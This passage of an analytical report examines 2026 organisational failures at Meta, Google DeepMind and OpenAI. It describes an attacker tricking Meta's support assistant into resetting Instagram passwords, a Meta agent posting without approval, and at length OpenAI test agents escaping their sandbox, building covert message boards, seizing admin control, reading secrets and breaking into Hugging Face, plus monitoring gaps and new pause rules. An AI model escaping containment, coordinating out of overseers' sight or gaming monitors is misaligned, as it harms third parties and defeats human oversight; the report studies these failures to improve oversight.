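Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the core team had a flat structure and no deadlines from above, and compared it to "a group science project" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). Other engineers had a much less comfortable flat structure. Meta's Applied AI unit, formed in March 2026, grew to about 6,500 people and reportedly had up to 50 staff for each manager (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). Meeting each of 50 people for half an hour a week would take a manager 25 hours, which could easily cancel out the benefit of fewer handovers.

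Meta had traditionally let engineers pick their teams, but many in the unit had not chosen to join. Meta ordered them to write tasks for AI models, build tests to check the answers and grade the code the models wrote. One engineer told Orosz that the work was interesting if you varied the technologies, but most found it hard to stay motivated.

A larger plan lay behind these moves, called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, which executives devised at a retreat in January 2026. Reuters reported it from internal documents and more than 20 interviews, and Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* summarises the findings. AI agents would take over much of the staff's daily work, "pods" of three to five people would replace teams of 10 to 20, and one unit head would oversee 30 to 50 staff. Some scenarios cut teams by as much as 60%. Meta confirmed the project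 but said that it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario, and that redeploying people had always been an alternative to dismissing them.

### What a usage target counts

Executives who want a company to adopt AI need a way to measure adoption. According to Particle News, one of Meta's targets for the first half of 2026 was for 65% of engineers to use AI for over three-quarters of the code they committed. Managers were also to look at how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) each engineer had used. Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to figures from The Information cited by Orosz, which would have cost about $900 million at Anthropic's list prices.

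Orosz thought much of this was waste from engineers running AI tools to raise their own token counts. The total alone can't show whether that is true, because an agent that rereads a large codebase uses a lot of tokens for good reasons. The measure is weak because it counts useful and wasted tokens alike, and an engineer who leaves an agent running to no purpose may add more to the total than one who solves a problem with an agent.

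The Reuters investigation gives some idea of what Meta got in return:

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms | +220% |
| Changes that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent resolving incidents | +70% |

An executive could truthfully report from these figures that incidents per code change had fallen by 56%, since incidents grew 1.4-fold while code changes grew 3.2-fold. But incidents per change that reached users rose by about 3%, and each incident took about 21% more staff time to resolve. Leaders can get the more favorable picture without anyone lying or keeping quiet, simply by asking for the number they have told everyone to raise.

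The first two rows may cover different kinds of work, and some internal changes are valuable even though no user sees them. The table therefore can't show what share of the AI-written code was useless. Meta declined to comment on the figures, according to TechSpot.

### The Instagram breach

On 30 May 2026, attackers began taking over Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House. This was a security breach, though Orosz calls it an outage. An attacker used software to seem to be in the account holder's area, told Meta's AI support assistant that the account had been hacked, and asked it to send a verification code to a new email address. The attacker then gave the assistant the code and received a password reset link. The assistant apparently never checked whether the address was connected to the account.

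Orosz's sources said that Instagram's trust and safety team, which would normally have watched for such attacks, had lost about half its staff to layoffs and data labelling. They thought the faulty change looked like one of many that AI had written and only another AI had reviewed. If they were right, Meta had removed human reviewers who might have caught the mistake beforehand and safety staff who might have noticed the attack.

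These sources are anonymous, and some of the numbers are rough. In June Gergely Orosz wrote that core teams had to give up 30–50% of their engineers to AI training, but by September, in *The Pulse*, he put the figure at 20–30%. He also guessed that Guy Rosen, the security chief who announced his departure on 2 June, had warned against the cuts and been ignored.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. Infrastructure teams gave internal warnings in March and April, according to TechSpot. In another incident in 2026, an in-house AI agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without approval, and sensitive company and user data became visible to employees not authorized to see it. A spokesperson confirmed this to The Information but said "no user data was mishandled". It is unclear whether Zuckerberg knew of the infrastructure teams' warnings before the layoffs, so it is hard to say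 whether someone filtered them out or a leader ignored them.

### What Meta's leaders heard

Meta's leaders could hardly have missed the anger. In April the company began recording keystrokes and mouse movements on US employees' laptops to train its AI agents, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition against it, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*. Staff filled the internal network with complaints, and some confronted Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. In the company's survey, favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55%. Even 55% is hard to reconcile with Blankevoort's description of the whole company as sick, although frightened people may give their employer cheerful answers.

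Staff also learned about the company's plans from the press. When Reuters reported in March that layoffs might reach 20% or more, Meta called the report "speculative". The planning documents later showed that executives had been considering cuts on that scale. Employees misled in this way have less reason to trust a manager who invites them to speak frankly. Bosworth admitted in a memo that leaders had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision" and had undermined trust.

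Late on 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round in November. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to disappointing AI agents, but Reuters could not determine the reason. The staff revolt and investors' doubts about AI spending are also plausible causes.

In a June memo, Zuckerberg admitted that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more", and promised to reduce the number of people under each manager. Meta later let employees pause the tracking and allowed some reassigned engineers to return to their old teams. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that by September the company was asking engineers in a key AI division if they wanted to lead teams again. The complaints reached Meta's leaders and led to some changes,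 but only after the company had laid off 10% of its staff and moved 7,000 others.

### DeepMind's missed deadlines

Google DeepMind's difficulties in 2026 began with a choice of priorities. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune investigation, relies on three current employees and one former employee. Google presented its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and had still not released the model in early August. At that time, Google's best available model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

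Three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding. One dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and agents, and said its teams were working on both.

The engineers offered this explanation a year after the event. None is reported as saying that anyone warned Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, or Sundar Pichai, Google's, in 2025. Someone may have warned them without effect, or almost everyone at Google may have made the same wrong bet. One engineer's remark that "a number of months have passed" by the time you realise the mistake suggests a shared wrong bet. A warning that autumn would also have been hard to believe, because Gemini 3 was outperforming every rival and OpenAI declared an internal emergency.

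By 2026 the engineers were aware of the strain. One had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that constant "crunch time" burns people out. That kind of pressure can start a capability trap. Two described Hassabis as distant. One had never seen him walk around the Gemini area, whereas Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was "incredibly hands-on". Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited the headquarters in Mountain View, California. On burnout, it said only that AI was intensely competitive and that some researchers had publicly said they were excited about their work.

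### Defence work and the reshuffle

The leaders knew what staff thought about defence work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to enlist Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, before resigning in June. London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service instead.

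A better reporting channel would have changed nothing here. The staff thought the deal was wrong, and Google's leaders either disagreed or thought it was worth making despite its drawbacks. OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar agreements, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would give up daily operations and become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab, which he runs from Mountain View. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Minutes after the announcement, news broke that Dean and several other prominent researchers were leaving. Three engineers saw the change in leadership as a shift of power from London to California. Google denied this and said that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research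 autonomy while Hassabis concentrated on science and long-term strategy.

One engineer thought the missed deadlines might have sped up the change, because Google usually responds to underperformance with a huge reorganisation. Google did not give this reason, and reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time.

The technical lag did not last. By December 2026 Google had released Gemini 4, which was among the strongest public models. But Google had said it was already training Gemini 4 before the reshuffle, so the new structure can't be the only reason it caught up.

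### Organisation, competition and luck

Meta's researchers could get a decision more directly than DeepMind's, who had to persuade Hassabis, who then had to persuade Pichai. Zuckerberg has full control of Meta and was so involved in its AI work that he hosted recruits at his homes, according to Sharma. But it was mostly the core lab that had this direct route, while a reassigned engineer in Applied AI might share a manager with 49 others. DeepMind's reshuffle also seems to shorten its researchers' route to Pichai, but they lose a chief executive of their own who could argue with him.

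Meta also reorganised far more often than DeepMind. Its AI organisation went through at least six upheavals between early 2025 and May 2026, while DeepMind's reporting lines shifted gradually before one abrupt change at the top. Frequent moves separate teams from the people who know their systems, even when nobody is afraid to share what they know. Several Meta teams told Orosz that they had struggled after their key engineers left for data labelling, because no one else knew the systems as well.

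People at both companies objected openly, but mostly in large groups or on their way out, so fear may still keep individual staff quiet. A petition with 1,500 names spreads the risk, and Blankevoort and Turner were leaving anyway. Current employees who spoke to reporters about technical failings generally did so anonymously. An engineer who reports a bad release usually does so alone, and has to face the next performance review.

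Organisation explains much less about which company had the better model. Meta was ahead of Google in the summer of 2026, even though its engineers were in revolt. DeepMind had the same chief executive that summer as when it led the field the previous winter. Rivals had also been hiring DeepMind's best people, partly with shares in companies about to go public. In a single week in June, it lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Zuckerberg expected agents to improve faster than they did, a forecasting error that a calmer company could also have made. The Instagram breach is harder to blame on rivals or on the technology, because Meta itself chose to halve the team that watched for account takeovers.

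## The signals OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI employees had seen parts of the problem since late May, but the company did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July.

Most accounts of the troubles at Meta and DeepMind come from engineers who spoke anonymously, but OpenAI published its own dated record of the Hugging Face intrusion in a technical report on 26 August. The report is more useful for working out when staff learned of each problem than why they acted as they did, because OpenAI didn't name the people involved or quote their messages.

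### From the first sighting to the discovery

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In many of these training runs, OpenAI had allowed neither internet access nor communication between agents. OpenAI did not say which team this was, what it made of these events, whether it told anyone else, or whether it could have stopped the runs.

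On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, and found that agents in the test were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The responders may have felt that ExploitGym explained the alert, since a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. OpenAI has not published their reasoning or said who received their advice.

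The day before, agents had also gained administrator control over the shared service, a worse problem that the responders apparently missed. The agents kept that control for more than a week.

Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents caused the service to fail. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found signs of the takeover. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it had found. It told the service's developer about the vulnerability on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. This would have been a quick and sensible response to an ordinary break-in, but according to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

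By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and stayed active there until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July the security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its own systems had been broken into.

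The last column of this table gives the closest match among the four failures: silence, information filtering, split knowledge and disregarded warnings.

| Signal | Who held it | How they classed it | Who could stop the tests | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 46 days before the breach | An unnamed internal team | Unknown | Unknown | Silence, filtering or split knowledge |
| 27 June, 14 days before | Security responders and on-call staff | An alert with a known cause | Unclear, since on-call staff only "advised" | Disregarded warning |
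| 5 July, 6 days before | Responders and incident leaders | A break-in to an internal service | Incident leaders, it seems | Split knowledge or filtering |
| 16 July, 5 days after | Staff in contact with Hugging Face | Another company's breach | Nobody knew that the tests were involved | Split knowledge |
| 19 July, 8 days after | Security responders | A security alert, then a company-wide incident | Incident responders, who did so | None, though the response took hours |

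### Why nobody put the signals together

The May sighting is the hardest to classify. It was silence if the team told nobody, and filtering if a manager played it down. Other teams may also have heard about it but had nothing to connect it with. A more ordinary possibility is that the engineers dealt with the immediate nuisance and went back to work, like the nurses who borrowed linen from another unit.

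The June alert comes closest to a disregarded warning, but the on-call staff investigated it before deciding. They may not have recognised it as a warning. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to reduce. People who often see agents cheat may come to see a new kind of cheating as more of the same. Vaughan thought that NASA came to accept its eroding seals in much the same way. OpenAI published nothing that confirms this explanation.

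How to interpret the July decision depends largely on what "not apparent" means. Perhaps no document that reached the leaders mentioned the message board. Or perhaps the notes from 27 June mentioned it, but nobody explained why it mattered. A duty to escalate would help in the first case, but in the second the response needed someone who understood how AI models learn.

Because OpenAI's staff treated the episode as a security break-in, they found the flaw, closed it and restored the service. If they had treated it as misalignment, meaning that a model was pursuing aims its developers did not intend, they would also have asked why the agents tried to get out and whether they would try again. The agents that built the second message board had been in training while the first one existed, and closing the flaw did not remove that experience.

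OpenAI was slow to reclassify the intrusion even after it was discovered. The company wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it was still updating in September, that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue".

A company can underestimate a risk when separate teams each hold one signal of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that agents are persistently working together against their restrictions start at 1 to 20, or about 5%, and each signal is three times as likely if they are doing so as if they are not. A team that sees one signal should raise the odds to 3 to 20, or about 13%, and might reasonably carry on. Someone who sees three signals should triple the odds three times, to 27 to 20, or about 57%.

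Even two independent signals would have raised the probability to only about 31%. The real gain would have been smaller because the June and July alerts partly reflected the same activity. Both alerts went to people who respond to security incidents, eight days apart, so connecting them should not have required much cooperation across the company.

### How much staff could have foreseen

The earlier clues look more ominous to anyone who knows about the break-in than they did at the time, so it is fairer to ask what each group could have concluded without that knowledge. OpenAI has published only part of what outsiders would need to judge this, because the technical report covers only the alerts that turned out to matter. The responders' decision in June was much more reasonable if they had handled hundreds of similar alerts that came to nothing than if they had handled three.

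Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The agents got out in July through a flaw OpenAI hadn't known about, so the repairs could have looked complete.

But staff could tell that something was wrong without foreseeing the attack, because agents were using the internet without permission. Such escapes had happened before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of which involved escapes from test environments. OpenAI was one of four companies that contributed internal models and information.

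Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that such behaviour had already led OpenAI to take a misaligned internal model offline for months while it developed new protections.

The case for acting grew stronger with each signal. In May, one agent's odd notes may not have justified stopping a training run, but telling the people responsible for security would have taken little effort. In June, responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through the network, which justified telling senior leaders even if the test continued. By 5 July, OpenAI had evidence that someone had taken over an internal service with an administrator's powers. Restarting within two days was questionable even if leaders had never heard of the message board.

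Staff also had to consider how much a pause would delay their work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pausing a test to investigate delays work by two days and a serious breach delays it by sixty. If the pause reliably prevents the breach, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 2/60, or about 3%. The actual incident did delay work at OpenAI, which reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day as the technical report, that it had paused some training and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Still, a lab that gets twenty alerts a month and pauses for two days after each would never finish a test, so staff need some way to tell which alerts deserve a pause.

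OpenAI accepted more blame in its blog post than in its technical report. The report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". In the blog post, OpenAI also admitted more directly that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates both versions, because an earlier response could still have failed, as the repairs of 5 and 6 July did.

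### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI plans to settle more of these decisions in advance, much as Kroll et al. and Campos et al. recommend. The technical report describes a framework of severity triggers, which are behaviours that staff must escalate whether or not they find them worrying. OpenAI lists attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. Each severity level will have its own response.

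The plan will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who can make decisions such as pausing a test, isolating a system, notifying other companies and approving a restart. If these rules had existed on 27 June, the on-call staff would have known whether they were deciding or only advising.

When monitoring software detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

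Under OpenAI's rule for severe alerts, the people who want to continue have to show that nothing is wrong, whereas before the Challenger launch Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was unsafe.

The events of 19 July suggest how much difference this could make. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 secrets stored in its systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. If staff had taken the full time allowed by both limits, they would have received a notification by 12:33 and paused the tests by 13:03, before the secrets were read. But responders linked the alert to ExploitGym only later, so at 13:03 they might not have known which tests to pause. OpenAI was also building tools to find and halt a given kind of test across the company.

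The time limits would have helped less on 27 June. The alert that day accurately flagged unusual activity, which the responders correctly traced to a test. The rule would have required a pause if "false positive" means that nothing happened, but if it means that nothing dangerous happened, the responders could have closed the alert and carried on. The severity triggers would have been more useful, because they include unauthorised coordination between agents, which the responders had found.

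Neither time limit clearly covers the May sighting, which seems to have come from people rather than an alert. OpenAI promises to "appropriately" escalate what employees notice, but sets no deadline.

The triggers could also become less effective with use. A team with a deadline can keep its test running by grading an alert as less severe, and if nothing bad follows, the lower grade may become normal. OpenAI could guard against this by having people with no stake in the test check the grades. Much of the plan was also unfinished in August, including the severity framework and a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

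### What faster alerts would have changed

OpenAI is also relying more on software that reads what agents write. Many models write out their reasoning about a task in a chain of thought, and another model can check this text for signs of cheating or plans to escape. Before the incident, OpenAI used such monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. No monitoring system alerted the researchers running the tests (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

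OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For its more capable Astra-class models, OpenAI requires monitoring of all tool use.

Automated alerts have an advantage over reports from employees because fear and politeness cannot suppress them. Three of the five signals in the table came from automated tools. But a person still had to decide what each alert meant. On 27 June the tool worked, but the people who read the alert let the test continue.

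OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had by then been back on the internet for about three days. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they should do well on this incident and may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate with the estimate. A monitor that pages staff many times a night will catch more real problems, but staff may stop taking its alerts seriously.

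An outside study, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), found weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI had by 21 July, before these changes. It did not assess the later expansion.

A day's warning is also much less than OpenAI already had. The June responders knew about the message board 14 days before the breach, and the May team knew 46 days before. New monitors would have helped if their alerts had been clearer or had gone to people with firmer instructions, but not if people had explained those alerts away too. The strongest argument for the new system is therefore its rule that severe alerts lead to a pause by default, but the estimate does not measure whether staff would follow that rule.

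OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone. That would remove the kind of judgement that failed in June, but it would also stop some harmless work. The people who set the thresholds would matter more, because they would decide in advance what counts as severe.

### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the period studied, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had around 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they had to delegate much of the reading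 to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The researchers report detailed findings about the agents but little about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting. The June and July alerts fell within that period, but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, after OpenAI had restarted testing. OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were out of scope. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before its release or check its claims, so the timeline of what staff knew depends on OpenAI's own account.

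The researchers took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it commented on emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in and that this affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. This disclosure makes the report more credible, but it also shows why investigators invited by a company are poorly placed to judge its managers.

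Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI, which built the model, chose the investigators and decided what they could see. They credit OpenAI for inviting anyone, but argue that questions about how it allowed the attack remain unanswered. This criticism is fair, because OpenAI asked the three researchers only about the agents, and in six days they could not have investigated both 1,200 agents and the decisions of the staff responsible for them.

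A longer investigation could have filled the gap only if it had asked who read the June alert, whom they told and what the leaders knew when they restarted the tests. The commission that investigated Challenger asked similar questions. The full investigation that METR recommends, as The Decoder describes it, would take weeks or months and could include interviews with staff, but its main questions are what the agents did, which safeguards were active and how training produced the behaviour.

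State governments may eventually obtain some of the answers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and The Next Web reports that 15 states had already told the company to preserve its documents. European rules may help less. They require companies to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that this duty begins only once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only.

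OpenAI had promised a review from the start and said on 21 July that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would oversee it (OpenAI, 2026). In the resulting technical report, OpenAI described the committee's role only in general terms and said that a separate review of how the company responds to such incidents was continuing.

OpenAI does not appear to have published that separate review by early December 2026. Its 25 September update covered its models' past activity. According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), OpenAI had by then notified dozens of outside parties and was still looking for more cases. It has not said publicly who decided on 27 June to let the test continue.

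## Warnings OpenAI executives received, and three dismissals

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They worried that OpenAI could neither judge how advanced the models were nor keep them secure. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further protections.

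The New York Times saw the messages and reported them on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) includes the opening of that article. The employees seem to have warned about the right problem, because OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. But it is unclear when they wrote or which tests they meant, so they may have meant a different problem.

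凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a longer Chinese summary of the article, adds that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and had also asked about possible flaws in the software OpenAI used to manage everyday security. The two employees said that each time the company ignored the question or acted too slowly. Staff also said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If so, a warning could reach the people who ran security without reaching Altman.

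OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every report seriously, has internal channels for security concerns and immediately acts on flaws that outsiders find. He also said OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

Outside researchers described a less welcoming company. In July the security firm Hacktron, using an Anthropic model, found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have let it read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI at first questioned its methods, and Stuckey wrote scornfully in a shared Slack channel about how far the researchers had gone. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for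 reporting flaws until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who all responded promptly.

Hacktron got the right person's attention but annoyed him. Objective-See could not get that attention through the official route, but did so easily once it went around that route. A faster queue would have helped Objective-See, but not Hacktron, nor the two employees, who already had an answer from top leadership.

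### Why executives discount warnings

The employees emailed top executives directly, so no manager in between softened the warning. The executives replied with a reason for carrying on, so they disregarded the warning, and information filtering does not explain why. Filtering could still have happened afterwards, if those executives never told Altman or the board.

Researchers who study failing software projects call this the deaf effect, in which a decision maker fails to hear, ignores or overrules bad news and continues as before. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), by Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson, found that people took a warning more seriously when they considered the messenger credible. In experiments published in 2016, Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur found that people were more likely to heed a messenger they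 saw as a partner than one they saw as an opponent. Executives who regard a safety team as a brake on the company are therefore less likely to heed its warnings, however good its evidence.

Decision makers also defend their own choices. For *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students divide up a company's research money. When a division did badly after being picked for funding, students gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million if they had picked it themselves and about $9 million if someone else had. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland found in 1993 that people were more willing to keep funding a project the closer it was to completion. Warnings about testing tend to arrive when a model is nearly ready, and they often go to whoever promised the release date.

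These studies mostly used students and invented projects, and many of the projects were losing money. OpenAI's models were working well, so its executives had a better reason to continue than Staw's students did. They may also have thought they could learn little from the warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of monitoring gaps are serious and that safety staff complain about 90% of the serious ones. A complaint then raises the chance that a gap is serious from 10% to 50% if staff also complain about 10% of the harmless gaps, but to only 14% if they complain about 60% of them.

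An executive who assumes that safety staff always want a delay is using something like the first calculation, usually without having checked the 60%. A lab could check that figure by recording each written warning, the response and what happened next. Executives who had good reason to say no could use the record to defend their decisions, and staff could see whether they were raising too many alarms.

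OpenAI's leaders did later act on a warning. On 28 September, the day before the Times article, the company said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because researchers had raised safety concerns. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and tried to break into other organisations, so the researchers no longer had to persuade anyone that such break-ins could happen.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

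OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff in the same week. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. Nothing in the reports connects the three with the emails to executives, and the Times did not name the employees who sent them.

Tomek Korbak studied chain-of-thought monitoring and was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Mikita Balesni worked on the same investigation and on getting AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

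OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) relayed early reports that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI later alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the intrusion (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

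On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In the letter and in posts on X, they described what the company had told them and how they answered. The last column of the table lists records that could help settle each dispute.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, as the researcher reports it | The researcher's answer | Records that could help |
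|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for such an investigation | His messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property | The documents he shared, and what his managers approved |
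| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | IT requests and access logs |

They also denied leaking the story behind a September article in The Information about a technique that made the Astra models harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their own work on limiting such techniques. Another rumour concerned a memo to the board that someone had shared. They said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they had had no chance to respond.

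OpenAI responded on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The reasons in the table may therefore be incomplete.

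### Whether the dismissals were justified

Korbak and Balesni agree that they talked a great deal to outsiders, so the dispute is over how much OpenAI had allowed. OpenAI says they broke "clear policies". Korbak and Balesni say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the policies were "being developed in real time". Only one of these accounts can be right for any given message, and OpenAI holds the documents that would show which.

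OpenAI has good reason to control such material. Details of how it trains an unreleased model could be very valuable to a competitor, and an employee who tries to remove the sensitive parts of a document may miss some. Balesni's good faith would not undo such a mistake. But it is hard to see why OpenAI could not tell Korbak in writing what he had done wrong, since that would have revealed nothing to the public or to rivals. Employers often follow legal advice not to give written reasons, though, so the lack of them is weak evidence of a pretext.

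OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. It fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. He said the main official reason was that he had leaked a brainstorming document by sharing it with outside researchers six months earlier. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him that the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". Zvi Mowshowitz relays his account in *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*.

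The resemblance makes retaliation more plausible, but it also has a more innocent explanation. People who worry about safety tend to consult outside experts, which gives them more chances to break confidentiality rules. A lab that enforced those rules evenly would still fire a disproportionate number of safety-minded employees. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar material for other reasons, such as recruiting or sales.

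As of early December, no regulator, court or oversight committee appears to have published findings on the dismissals. METR declined to comment to NPR. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that the case shows how far AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

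The three researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI might use the firings to end its work with METR, but in mid-November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

### The effect on colleagues

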